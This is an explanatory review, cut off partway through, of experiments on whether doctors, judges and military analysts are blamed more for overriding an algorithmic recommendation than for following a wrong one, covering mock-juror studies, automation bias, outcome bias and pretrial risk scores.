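# Blame for overriding an algorithmic recommendation in medicine, the courts and military targeting

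## What is being compared when someone is blamed for an override?

A decision aid is a tool, from a paper score to an AI system, that advises a person who keeps the final decision. Some radiologists read scans alongside software that marks suspected bleeding, judges in some courts see a computed estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and some armed forces use software that proposes targets for an analyst to approve or reject. A professional overrides the aid by deciding against its recommendation. Since at least 2006, psychologists and legal scholars have run experiments on how people judge a professional who overrides an aid that turns out to be right. Much of this work tests the suspicion that people judge a professional more harshly for an error made by overriding the aid than for one made by following it. If they do, a professional has a reason to follow advice that she doubts.

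Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital with signs of a stroke. A radiologist sees no bleeding on the brain scan, but AI software flags a bleed. She keeps to her own reading. The bleed turns out to be real, the patient is harmed, and a lawsuit follows. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist who studies radiology, led an experiment in which mock jurors judged a case much like this one. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* summarises the experiment. The flag seems to make the radiologist's position worse, but it is hard to say what it is worse than.

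The clinician could have followed the software or overridden it, and the software could have been right or wrong, which gives four cases. The patient has a bleed in all four.

| | The software was right | The software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The radiologist follows it** | Correct acceptance: the software flags the bleed, she reports it, and the patient gets treatment. | Wrong acceptance: the software finds nothing, she agrees, and the bleed goes untreated. |
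| **The radiologist overrides it** | Wrong override: the software flags the bleed, she reports a clear scan, and the bleed goes untreated. | Correct override: the software finds nothing, she reports a bleed anyway, and the patient gets treatment. |

The bleed is in every cell because a fair comparison holds the harm fixed. Software can also flag bleeding that is not there, and a radiologist who accepts that finding may put a healthy patient through needless treatment. That is also a wrong acceptance, but it causes a different kind of harm, so comparing it with a missed bleed would mean comparing injuries as well as decisions.

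Correct overrides are seldom judged. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, remark that people do not usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. Similarly, a radiologist who catches a bleed that the software missed has done her job, but no jury will review her decision.

### Two comparisons that look like one

A blame asymmetry exists when people judge a wrong override more harshly than a wrong acceptance that did the same harm. An experimenter can test for one with just two groups of readers. One group reads about a doctor who rejected good advice, the other reads about a doctor who took bad advice, and both rate how much the doctor is to blame.

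It is a different matter to ask whether the aid itself changed anything. For that the experimenter needs a further group, whose members read about a doctor who made the same error with no aid in the room. Extra blame for a wrong override, compared with that unaided error, is an override penalty. Reduced blame for a wrong acceptance, compared with the same unaided error, is cover. The quantities fit together by simple arithmetic:

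blame asymmetry = override penalty + cover

Either term alone can therefore produce the whole asymmetry. Suppose 100 mock jurors hear each version of the missed bleed, and 50 would find against a radiologist who worked without software. Every number in the next table is invented. The columns for the three kinds of error show how many jurors find against her.

| Invented pattern | No aid | Wrong override | Wrong acceptance | Override penalty | Cover | Blame asymmetry |
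|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 50 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Cover only | 50 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Some of each | 50 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| More blame either way | 50 | 80 | 60 | 30 | −10 | 20 |

In every row the gap between overriding the software and following it is 20 jurors, so a radiologist who thinks about lawsuits while she reads a scan has the same incentive to follow it in all four. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the software faces a different situation in each. Under "penalty only", buying it can increase its radiologists' legal exposure after an error but not reduce it, and under "cover only" the reverse is true. To close the gap, a court would have to treat overrides more leniently under "penalty only" and, under "cover only", stop excusing people who followed bad advice.

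Much of the best-known evidence cannot be used to distinguish these rows. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave American adults a case in which a doctor accepts or rejects a chemotherapy dose that an AI system recommends. All four versions of the case included the AI system, and they state that their study does not cover doctors who received no such advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the design in the United States and Germany, again with no version that left out the AI system. In both studies the hospital already used the software routinely, so it was an adopted system, meaning a decision aid that an institution has approved and made part of ordinary work. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore leave open whether a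 hospital should adopt such a tool.

Bernstein's experiment included an unaided radiologist, so it can separate penalty from cover. The older *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo, 2006) can too. Its participants put roughly the same fault on a doctor who defied a computerised aid as on a doctor who used none, and less on a doctor who followed it, which is cover without penalty. Some participants read about a doctor who wrongly agreed with the aid, and others about a doctor who wrongly gave up his own opinion to follow it. The radiologist in the table above merely agreed. Seeing the bleed and then deferring to the software would be, on the face of it, a more troubling mistake, but Pezzo reports reduced fault for both agreeing and deferring.

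A doctor can also have an aid and never consult it, a situation outside the four cells. In *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid*, Pezzo, Nash and colleagues (2021) found that readers rated a physician who left an available aid unconsulted no lower than one whose story mentioned no aid. They gave low ratings to a physician who consulted the aid and then ignored it. If that holds outside the laboratory, a doctor who expects to disagree with the software is safer from blame if he doesn't open it.

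### Blame, liability and social cost

"Blame" has had several meanings so far. In the narrow sense, it is a judgement that someone acted badly and deserves criticism or punishment for it. Colleagues, patients and newspapers can all blame someone without following any procedure.

Legal liability for malpractice in the United States or Germany generally requires proof that the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A doctor breaches the duty by falling short of the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the same circumstances. A patient's family may blame a radiologist and still lose in court because the bleed would have killed the patient anyway. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that causation was not in dispute, so that they had only the doctor's conduct to judge.

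Defying a decision aid can also affect verdicts and punishment differently within one trial. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006), in *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, sent a filmed malpractice trial to a national sample of adults. The doctor in the film had to diagnose possible appendicitis, and in some versions he used the Alvarado Score, a points system for diagnosing it. Jurors were more likely to find that he had fallen below the standard of care when the score pointed to appendicitis and he ignored it. Among jurors who found against him, those who saw him defy the aid wanted harsher punishment whether the aid had advised for or against acting.

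Social cost is the burden an override places on a person regardless of what a court decides. It includes lost standing among colleagues or patients, lost time, and the duty to explain oneself. Pezzo's readers rated how likely they were to recommend the doctor and how negligent he had been, and the first rating is a rough measure of standing. Lost time is easier to observe. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a journal of managed care, about research on whether radiologists who use AI read each image once or twice. This small choice can shape how jurors assign responsibility, and a second reading takes minutes that the radiologist could have spent on another patient.

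Overriding a recommendation takes time and explanation on the day, as much for a correct override as for a wrong one. Blame comes later, and only if the override was wrong and somebody notices. A radiologist who agrees with the software signs and moves on to the next scan, while one who disagrees may look again, call a colleague and write a note. Even if nobody ever punished a wrong override, some pressure to go along with the aid would remain.

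### Judging by results

All three kinds of error in the invented table end with a harmed patient, and people tend to think worse of a decision when they know it ended badly, which is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey demonstrated this in experiments that gave participants the odds the decision-maker had faced. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician went ahead with it. Twenty students rated such decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The bypass decision averaged 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, though the physician had the same information in both versions.

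The sample was small, at twenty students, and each student saw both endings. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people and showed each person only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. The 44 participants who said one should not consider the outcome also showed the bias.

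It is sometimes reasonable to judge by results. Baron and Hershey point out that an evaluator who does not know what the decision-maker knew can treat a bad result as a clue that she had warning of it. Jurors are often in this position because they cannot fully recover what the radiologist noticed at the time. Judging by results becomes a bias when the evaluator has all the information that the decision-maker had and still rates her lower because of bad luck. Hindsight bias is a related error in which people who know what happened overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Leonard Berlin, quoted in the review *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an image, even lay jurors can see it and find it hard to excuse the specialist who missed it.

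Outcome bias may contribute to a blame asymmetry, but it cannot explain one by itself, because a wrong override and a wrong acceptance end equally badly. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, participants judged simple gambles and learned what the rejected option would have paid. They rated a decision lower when the rejected option would have done better. That comparison may be easier to make after a wrong override, because the record shows the better option, along with the software's flag and the time, whereas nobody in the room proposed the better option before a wrong acceptance.

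### Following the machine without fear

People also follow bad advice when no one is threatening to blame them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) describes two kinds of error that imperfect aids can lead to: omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on the aid's wrong advice.

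Wrong algorithmic suggestions can make specialists much less accurate. A 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The AI was fake and the experimenters chose its error rate, so these figures do not predict error rates in a clinic. They do show that trained specialists can give up correct judgements even without the threat of a lawsuit.

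Automation bias and fear of blame can both lead people to accept wrong recommendations, and reviewers cannot tell from a log of approvals which was the cause. A radiologist with automation bias believes the software, while one who fears blame may think it is wrong and sign anyway. Better information about the software's error rate might help the first but do little for the second, who already doubts the software. The two causes may also interact, since according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability as well as with the task and the interface.

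### Target nominations

The same four outcomes arise when the recommendation concerns whom or what to attack. A target nomination is a proposal, here generated by software, that a person or place be treated as a military target, subject to human approval. A wrong acceptance can kill people who were never lawful targets, and a wrong override leaves a real target alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software nominates 100 buildings and that 10 of them are ordinary homes. An analyst who approves all 100 may give a later inquiry somebody to question, but she leaves those 10 households in the same danger as if no analyst existed. To protect them she needs enough information and time to recognise a home, the authority to stop the nomination, and some confidence that she will not suffer too much for using it. Pressure to decide quickly makes this harder. *What is Human in Judgment?*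 (2026), a study that compares the US Military Academy with the general public, notes that the need for faster decisions could lead officers to hand them to AI systems that they know make errors. An analyst who spots six of the ten homes but expects trouble for every rejection may stop only the two or three nominations that she could prove wrong to a sceptical superior.

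## Are doctors who reject a correct recommendation judged more harshly than doctors who follow a wrong one?

Doctors who wrongly override a decision aid are usually judged more harshly than doctors who cause the same harm by following one. Most experiments found this, with participants including students, adults eligible for jury service and practising doctors. The gap is large in some experiments and close to nothing in others. Experiments that also included a doctor with no aid disagree about the source of the gap. In the oldest, following the aid reduced blame compared with having no aid, but overriding it did not increase blame. In the largest recent one, on radiologists, overriding the aid clearly increased blame, and there was little sign that following it reduced blame.

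### Students and a filmed trial

Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors*, first gave 59 undergraduates a story about a doctor who reached either a right or a wrong diagnosis, with or without a computerised aid. According to Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), in *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, the story described the aid as right more often than doctors in general, and the doctor as thorough, considering several causes and ordering tests. When the doctor followed the aid and missed the diagnosis, students thought him less negligent than a doctor who made the same mistake without an aid. When the diagnosis was right, they rated his decision lower than the same decision made without an aid. Pezzo and Pezzo explain this by saying that people give the aid some of the credit as well as some of the blame.

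In Pezzo and Pezzo's second experiment, 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read about a patient who died after a wrong diagnosis. Doctors who had followed the aid were blamed less, but the experiment found no added blame for doctors who had overridden it. If each participant judged one of the story's four versions, about 80 people judged each, which is enough to detect a large increase in blame for overriding but could easily miss a modest one. The medical students were more lenient than the undergraduates. When asked to guess how a layperson would answer, they gave guesses that matched the undergraduates' answers, so they already knew that following the aid would spare them some blame.

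A 2021 study by Pezzo, Nash and colleagues again found that following an aid's advice gave doctors some protection from blame. University students imagined themselves as jurors in a malpractice trial over a misdiagnosis that left the patient with life-changing complications. According to Nurek and Kostopoulou's summary, the students rated a doctor who followed the aid's wrong suggestion more favourably than one who rejected a correct suggestion or one whose story mentioned no aid.

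Arkes and colleagues came closer to courtroom conditions. They sent a filmed trial about an appendicitis case to 1,000 adults on DVD, and 655 returned usable answers. The eight versions of the trial varied whether the doctor used the Alvarado Score, whether the patient's symptoms were worth 4 points (which does not fit appendicitis) or 7 (which makes it probable), and whether the doctor's choice to operate or wait suited those symptoms. The patient came to the same harm in every version.

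Unlike the later written cases, this design separates the effect of the score from the effect of the symptoms. A doctor who defies the score also disregards the symptoms it adds up, so jurors might condemn him simply for neglecting a sick patient. In the versions without the score, jurors heard about the same symptoms and saw the same decisions, so any extra blame in the versions with the score must come from the score.

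That extra blame does not seem to affect the verdict. The 2006 conference poster had reported otherwise, but the later journal article, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2008), reports that use of the aid had no influence on whether jurors thought the doctor had met the standard of care. Jurors sided with him if he operated on a patient with many symptoms or did not operate on one with few, whether or not he had a score to consult. The article is the more considered account, so the poster's finding about verdicts should carry little weight.

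The poster and the article both report harsher punishment for doctors who defied the score. In the poster, only the 249 jurors who found against the doctor rated punishment, on a ten-point scale. That leaves only about 31 jurors per version, and part of the difference may come from which jurors found against the doctor in each version. The finding also matters less to a doctor than a change in verdicts would, because jurors' anger affects him only if he loses.

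### A dose of chemotherapy

Tobia and colleagues ran their chemotherapy experiment in March 2020. Of the 2,060 Americans who finished it, they excluded 693 for failing comprehension checks and 11 for other reasons, leaving 1,356. Each participant read one version of a scenario in which an AI system recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual one, 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with higher ratings meaning less risk of liability.

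Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans, and between 2023 and 2024 with 248 German physicians. They chose Germany because its courts appoint other doctors as independent experts, whose opinion often settles whether a doctor was negligent. The table gives the average ratings from all four samples.

| Advice and decision | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
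|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose advised, doctor accepts | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Unusual dose advised, doctor accepts | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose advised, doctor rejects | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose advised, doctor rejects | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The 6.07 for German physicians corrects a figure that Tacconelli and colleagues print as 60.07. The scale ends at 7, and their confidence intervals for the differences between groups fit 6.07.

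Before running the experiment, Tobia and colleagues considered whether jurors would care only that the doctor followed the AI, only that the treatment was standard, about both, or about neither. They concluded that jurors care about both, and called this the "follow both" model. When the AI advised the unusual dose, the ratings did not bunch at two separate points, as they should have if some jurors looked only at the AI's advice and others only at the standard dose. When asked directly, 77% of participants rated the importance of both considerations at or above the midpoint of the scale.

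In the American averages for 2020, doctors who rejected the AI's advice scored 1.22 points lower than those who followed it, whether they gave the standard or the unusual dose. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 0.68 points higher than those who gave the unusual one, whether they followed or rejected the advice. The effects of following the advice and giving the standard dose therefore add together.

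In the most quoted comparison, where the AI recommended the standard dose, the gap between accepting and rejecting was 1.90 points, a very large difference. But jurors marked down the doctor who rejected that dose both for going against the AI, which accounted for 1.22 points of the gap, and for giving five times the usual dose, which accounted for the other 0.68. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, rejecting it meant giving the standard dose, so the two effects partly offset each other and the gap shrank to 0.54.

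Most professionals who distrust a machine's unusual suggestion would probably fall back on ordinary practice, as did the doctor in this experiment who rejected the AI's unusual dose and gave the standard one. He scored 4.55, lower than the 5.09 for the doctor who gave the unusual dose on the AI's advice. The legal scholars whose hypothetical case Tobia and colleagues borrowed had expected the reverse, because malpractice law favours customary treatment.

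Tobia and colleagues nevertheless call accepting and rejecting unusual advice equivalent, and Tacconelli and colleagues say the same of their own samples. Both teams used a test that treats any gap smaller than half a standard deviation as too small to matter. That margin is generous, since on the American ratings of 2023 it is about 0.8 points, larger than the 0.71-point gap that Tacconelli and colleagues read as an incentive to accept standard advice. In 2020 the gap for unusual advice was statistically significant. For German physicians, the interval around the gap for unusual advice runs from −0.12 to 0.67, so there could be no difference or one nearly as large as the American gap for standard advice.

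### Why the American gap shrank

Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American result as a replication, and the four versions did rank in the same order as before. But the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71, and the penalty for defying the AI while giving the same dose fell from 1.22 to 0.42. The samples are too large for chance to explain these drops. The 95% confidence interval for the 2023 gap is 0.45 to 0.97, far below the earlier 1.90.

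The change came mostly from Americans being more lenient in 2023 than in 2020 toward doctors who rejected the AI's advice. Those doctors' average ratings rose by 0.87 points when the AI had advised the standard dose and by 0.48 when it had advised the unusual one. The ratings of doctors who accepted the advice barely changed for the unusual dose and fell by 0.32 points for the standard one.

One possible cause is a less attentive sample. Tacconelli and colleagues recruited through a different commercial panel and excluded nearly half of their American participants for failing attention checks or not finishing, compared with about a third in 2020. Careless answers blur the differences between versions. But random answers on a seven-point scale average 4, so they should have lowered the 4.55 average, which instead rose to 5.03. Participants who tend to agree with any statement could have raised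 it, so panel quality may explain part of the change.

Another possibility is that people had learned more about AI. By 2023 many Americans had used a chatbot and caught it making a mistake, and people who have seen AI be confidently wrong may find it easier to excuse a doctor who distrusts it. This would fit the rise in the ratings of overrides, but neither experiment tests it, because they sampled different people three years apart. It also conflicts with the prediction by Tobia and colleagues that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common. Tacconelli and colleagues collected their American answers in 2023 and published them in September 2026, so a sample drawn today might differ again.

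The German samples are inconclusive, but they show that the pattern depends on who is judging. The next table uses the differences between the averages above to show how many points a doctor lost by going against the AI, compared with a doctor who gave the same dose on its advice.

| Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.22 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
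| Unusual | 1.22 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.07 |

German physicians hardly objected when a colleague rejected the AI's advice and gave the standard dose. They did object when he rejected it to give an unusual dose, five times the standard amount. When the AI had recommended the unusual dose, however, they rated giving it as highly as giving the standard one. Among German laypeople, the AI's advice mattered less than in the other groups and the standard dose mattered relatively more.

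The physicians were also the most lenient judges overall, rating decisions 0.67 points higher than the American adults did. Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that doctors defer more to a fellow doctor's choices. The physicians were 248 unpaid volunteers from four university hospitals, and few are likely to have the forensic experience of a court-appointed expert in Germany.

### The missed bleed and the missed cancer

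Unlike the chemotherapy studies, the experiment that Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 included a version in which the radiologist worked without AI. It used two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) reports that the 1,334 participants were US adults aged 18 to 89 whose main language was English. They answered yes or no to the question "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?", and a "no" sided with the patient.

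Participants saw one of five versions, and the radiologist missed the abnormality in all of them. In the first three, there was no AI, the AI also found nothing, or the AI found the abnormality. The other two repeated the versions with AI and added an error rate. Where the AI had found nothing, some participants learned that its false omission rate was 1%, meaning that 1 in 100 of the scans it passes as clear contains an abnormality. Where the AI had flagged the scan, some learned that its false discovery rate was 50%, meaning that half of its flags are false alarms. In *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie gives the percentages who sided with the patient.

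| What participants read | Brain bleed (652 people) | Lung cancer (682 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI also found nothing, with its 1% false omission rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality, with its 50% false discovery rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, the override penalty is 16.6 percentage points (72.9 against 56.3) and the cover is 6.3 (56.3 against 50.0), for a total blame asymmetry of 22.9. In the cancer case, the penalty is 13.5 points, the cover 1.7 and the asymmetry 15.2. Neither cover figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, but with only about 130 participants per condition, cover of five or six points could easily go undetected. The penalty is much larger than the cover in both cases, whereas Pezzo and Pezzo found the opposite.

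The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Pezzo and Pezzo's readers learned that the aid was right more often than doctors in general. Bernstein's participants learned about the AI's accuracy only in the conditions that gave an error rate, and in those conditions agreeing with the AI protected the radiologist. When participants knew that the AI rarely passes a scan that contains a bleed, the share who sided with the patient fell to 34.0%, which is 22.3 points lower than when the radiologist used no AI. In the cancer case the drop was 8.8 points. Agreement with a tool may excuse a doctor mainly when jurors have a reason to think the tool is good. Bernstein's team instead suggests that any mention of the AI's errors reminds jurors that perception is fallible and makes them more lenient toward the radiologist.

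Disclosing the false alarms also helped the radiologist who had overridden the AI. In the brain-bleed case, 48.8% of participants sided against her, which was not significantly different from the result with no AI. In the cancer case, the share fell from 78.7% to 73.1%, still 7.9 points higher than with no AI. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers suggested that participants may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes as differing in severity.

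Bernstein told Brown University that people often take AI to be "magic", and that they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know that it errs. The results support this, but disclosure also helped the radiologist who had agreed with the AI, and in the cancer case it helped her slightly more than the one who had overridden it. When the error rate was disclosed, the gap between overriding and agreeing was 14.8 points for the brain bleed, down from 22.9, and 16.7 points for the cancer, up from 15.2. A radiologist who expected lawyers to disclose error rates would worry less about being sued over either kind of error, but she would still be better off agreeing with the software.

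The cancer figures are more worrying for anyone who hopes to remove the asymmetry by publishing error rates, though the comparison is imperfect. Participants learned either the false omission rate or the false discovery rate, never both, whereas in a real trial each side would present whichever rate helped its case.

No version had the radiologist see the bleed and then defer to the software, so these percentages don't show whether American jurors would excuse that as readily as the students in Pezzo and Pezzo's study did.

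### Reading the scan once or twice

The same group used the brain bleed case again in a 2026 study in *Nature Health*. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 participants read about a radiologist who overrode a correct AI flag. In one version she looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, and found no bleed either time. Because of her report, the treating physician gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible brain damage.

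AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports a study in which participants judged a radiologist who made an error despite correct AI advice. The researchers told them that a radiologist must use the skill and care ordinarily used by radiologists in the circumstances. When the radiologist had done a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had done two readings and made the same error against the same advice, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

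The 74.7% is close to the 72.9% from the 2025 experiment, which is reassuring because the new participants were answering nearly the same question. The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI in 2025. This suggests that a second reading removes most of the override penalty, but the evidence is weaker than a comparison within a single experiment would be, because the 2026 experiment had no version without AI.

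Jurors may have favored the radiologist who read the scan twice because she spent more effort on it, or because she formed an opinion before the AI could influence her. The difference matters to hospitals because a radiologist can look twice at a scan after the AI's flag has appeared without ever forming her own view. The experiment also doesn't show whether two readings help when the AI misses the abnormality too.

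Baird expects radiologists to respond to results like these by disagreeing with AI less often, which would mean more follow-up scans and more anxiety for patients whom the software has flagged by mistake. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he told Penn State. The experiment with mock jurors shows that radiologists would have a reason to disagree less, but not that they do.

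### How far a mock juror is from a courtroom

Except for the filmed trial, these experiments consist of about a page of text and a question. Participants do not deliberate. In a real trial, each side would call a medical expert, and the jury would hear one of them defend the decision to distrust the software. Tobia and colleagues suggest that jurors may tend to believe whichever expert favours the AI, which would widen the gap, but none of these studies tested this. Arkes and colleagues, who showed jurors something like a trial, found no effect of the aid on the verdict in their published article, while the researchers who used short texts did find effects on liability. The format may explain the difference. But the aid Arkes and colleagues tested, the Alvarado Score, is simpler than an AI system, and their study is nearly twenty years old, so the difference could come from the aid or the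 period as much as from the film.

Nobody knows what rating corresponds to losing a case, and the lowest American average in the chemotherapy experiments, 3.87 out of 7, is near the middle of the scale. Bernstein's yes-or-no question is closer to what a jury decides. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, but Tobia and colleagues point out that the experiments still matter, because lawyers negotiating a settlement consider what a jury would probably have done.

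Participants in the experiments on doctors also judge only the doctor, so those who partly blame the software can show it only by judging her less harshly. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, an article in *npj Digital Public Health*, participants held a hospital more responsible for an injury that involved AI than for one that involved only a human physician, and they were more likely to say that they would complain or take legal action. The reaction was weaker when physicians had worked interactively with the AI. Adopting an AI system may shift some of the blame from doctors to their hospital.

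In all the experiments on liability, the patient suffers harm, because without an injury there is no case. The experiments therefore measure only how likely a doctor is to lose a lawsuit once something has gone wrong. A doctor who is nearly certain that the AI has made a mistake also has to consider how much more likely harm becomes if she follows it. Tobia and colleagues say that this added risk can and should outweigh the legal advantage of following the AI.

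Readers also use the harm to judge whether the advice was right. If the patient suffers after the doctor rejects the advice, they naturally infer that it was good, and if the patient suffers after she accepts it, that it was bad. This inference is fair in the brain bleed case, because the patient did have a bleed. It is weaker in the chemotherapy case, because a very sick patient might have done badly on either dose. A defence lawyer would point this out in court, but readers of the vignette don't hear that argument.

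Nurek and Kostopoulou had 730 British adults imagine visiting a family doctor for stomach pain and constipation. The doctor consults an NHS-approved program that lists several harmless explanations and one serious disease, and recommends a test to rule the disease out. The doctor either orders the test or does not. Participants rated their satisfaction from 0 to 100 before and after learning whether they had the disease.

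When the test was non-invasive, participants whose doctor followed the program were about 20 points more satisfied before learning the outcome than those whose doctor did not. The gap grew to about 31 points if the disease turned out to be serious. It was still about 17 points if the disease turned out to be harmless, even though the doctor had been right to skip the test. So patients may also be less satisfied with a doctor who correctly overrides the program, an effect that no malpractice experiment could detect.

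Part of the 17 points may reflect a wish for tests rather than a view about the program, because following the program always meant doing more for the patient in this study. No version had the program advise against a test and the doctor order one anyway, and no version left out the program. Participants were even happier when the recommended test was invasive, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The sample was also unusually well educated, with about 81% holding a degree, because the company that recruited it made a mistake.

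## Are judges blamed more for departing from a risk score?

In the experiments that test this most directly, Americans blamed a judge about as much for a mistake made by following an algorithm as for one made by overriding it. Doctors, by contrast, are usually blamed more when they override. Yet bail judges in Kentucky became markedly more lenient after a new law recommended leniency, and the economist who studied the change thinks the recommendation left judges with less to lose from a bad release. Both findings can be true if judges fear blame that the public would not give them.

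### What a judge learns from a risk score

American courts use risk scores mainly at two stages. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and whether to require a deposit with the court first, called money bail. After a conviction, a judge chooses the sentence. At either stage, a score can estimate from facts on record how likely the person is to be arrested again. A pretrial score usually also estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date.

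Most of these tools are simpler than the word "AI" suggests. They mostly rely on older statistical methods, and even the commercial tool COMPAS seems to work roughly like a weighted sum, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history. It gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violence.

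These scores are predictions, and a court needs a rule to turn them into advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the rule in Dane County, Wisconsin. If both scores were 4 or lower and there was no violence flag, the advice was a signature bond, meaning release on a signed promise to return. If either score was 6 or there was a violence flag, the advice was a large cash bail. In the remaining cases it was a small cash bail. Another county could use the same scores with different cutoffs, because the cutoffs depend on how much risk officials will accept.

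The predictions are better than chance but often wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools. Given one randomly chosen defendant who went on to misbehave and one who did not, the tools gave the first a higher risk score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge would therefore make many mistakes by following such a tool in every case or by often overriding it.

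### Surden's prediction

In 2021 the legal scholar Harry Surden described a judge who releases a defendant with a high risk score. When the defendant commits a crime, her critics find in the record a seemingly precise number that she disregarded. Surden argued that adopting the score would have been safer because "she can always point to the numerical risk score as a justification". His scenario includes both an override penalty, because the score makes the release look worse, and cover, because a judge who follows the score can shift some of the blame onto it.

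Judges already had a reason to be harsh before they had risk scores. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, points out that a bail judge's mistakes are visible only when she is lenient. If she releases someone who then kills a stranger, the evening news reports it. But one man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 spent 83 days in jail because he could not pay bail of $7,500, and nobody can find out whether he would have come to court if he had been released without bail.

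American judges are largely immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so the blame they face is mostly political. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), the study of Kentucky, gives some examples. The district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics objected, among other things, that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. In New York City, where legislators had restricted bail, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. These are anecdotes, and the Milwaukee official was a prosecutor, but they fit both parts of Surden's prediction.

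### A drunk driver on probation

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested a scenario very like Surden's, though they designed it without knowing of his. In every version, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who later drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian.

Their first study had seven versions. In one, the judge decided without advice. In the other six, she had advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer, or both. The advice was either probation, which she followed, or prison, which she rejected. Readers rated the judge's blame from 1 ("none at all") to 10 ("a great deal"), and Ozer and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Before analysing the answers, they registered the prediction that following the algorithm would reduce blame and disregarding it would increase blame.

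The study pooled two samples designed to represent the US population. One came from an online panel in June 2021 and included the 923 of 1,500 people who passed the attention checks. The other included 1,842 people from a survey panel run by the University of Chicago's National Opinion Research Center.

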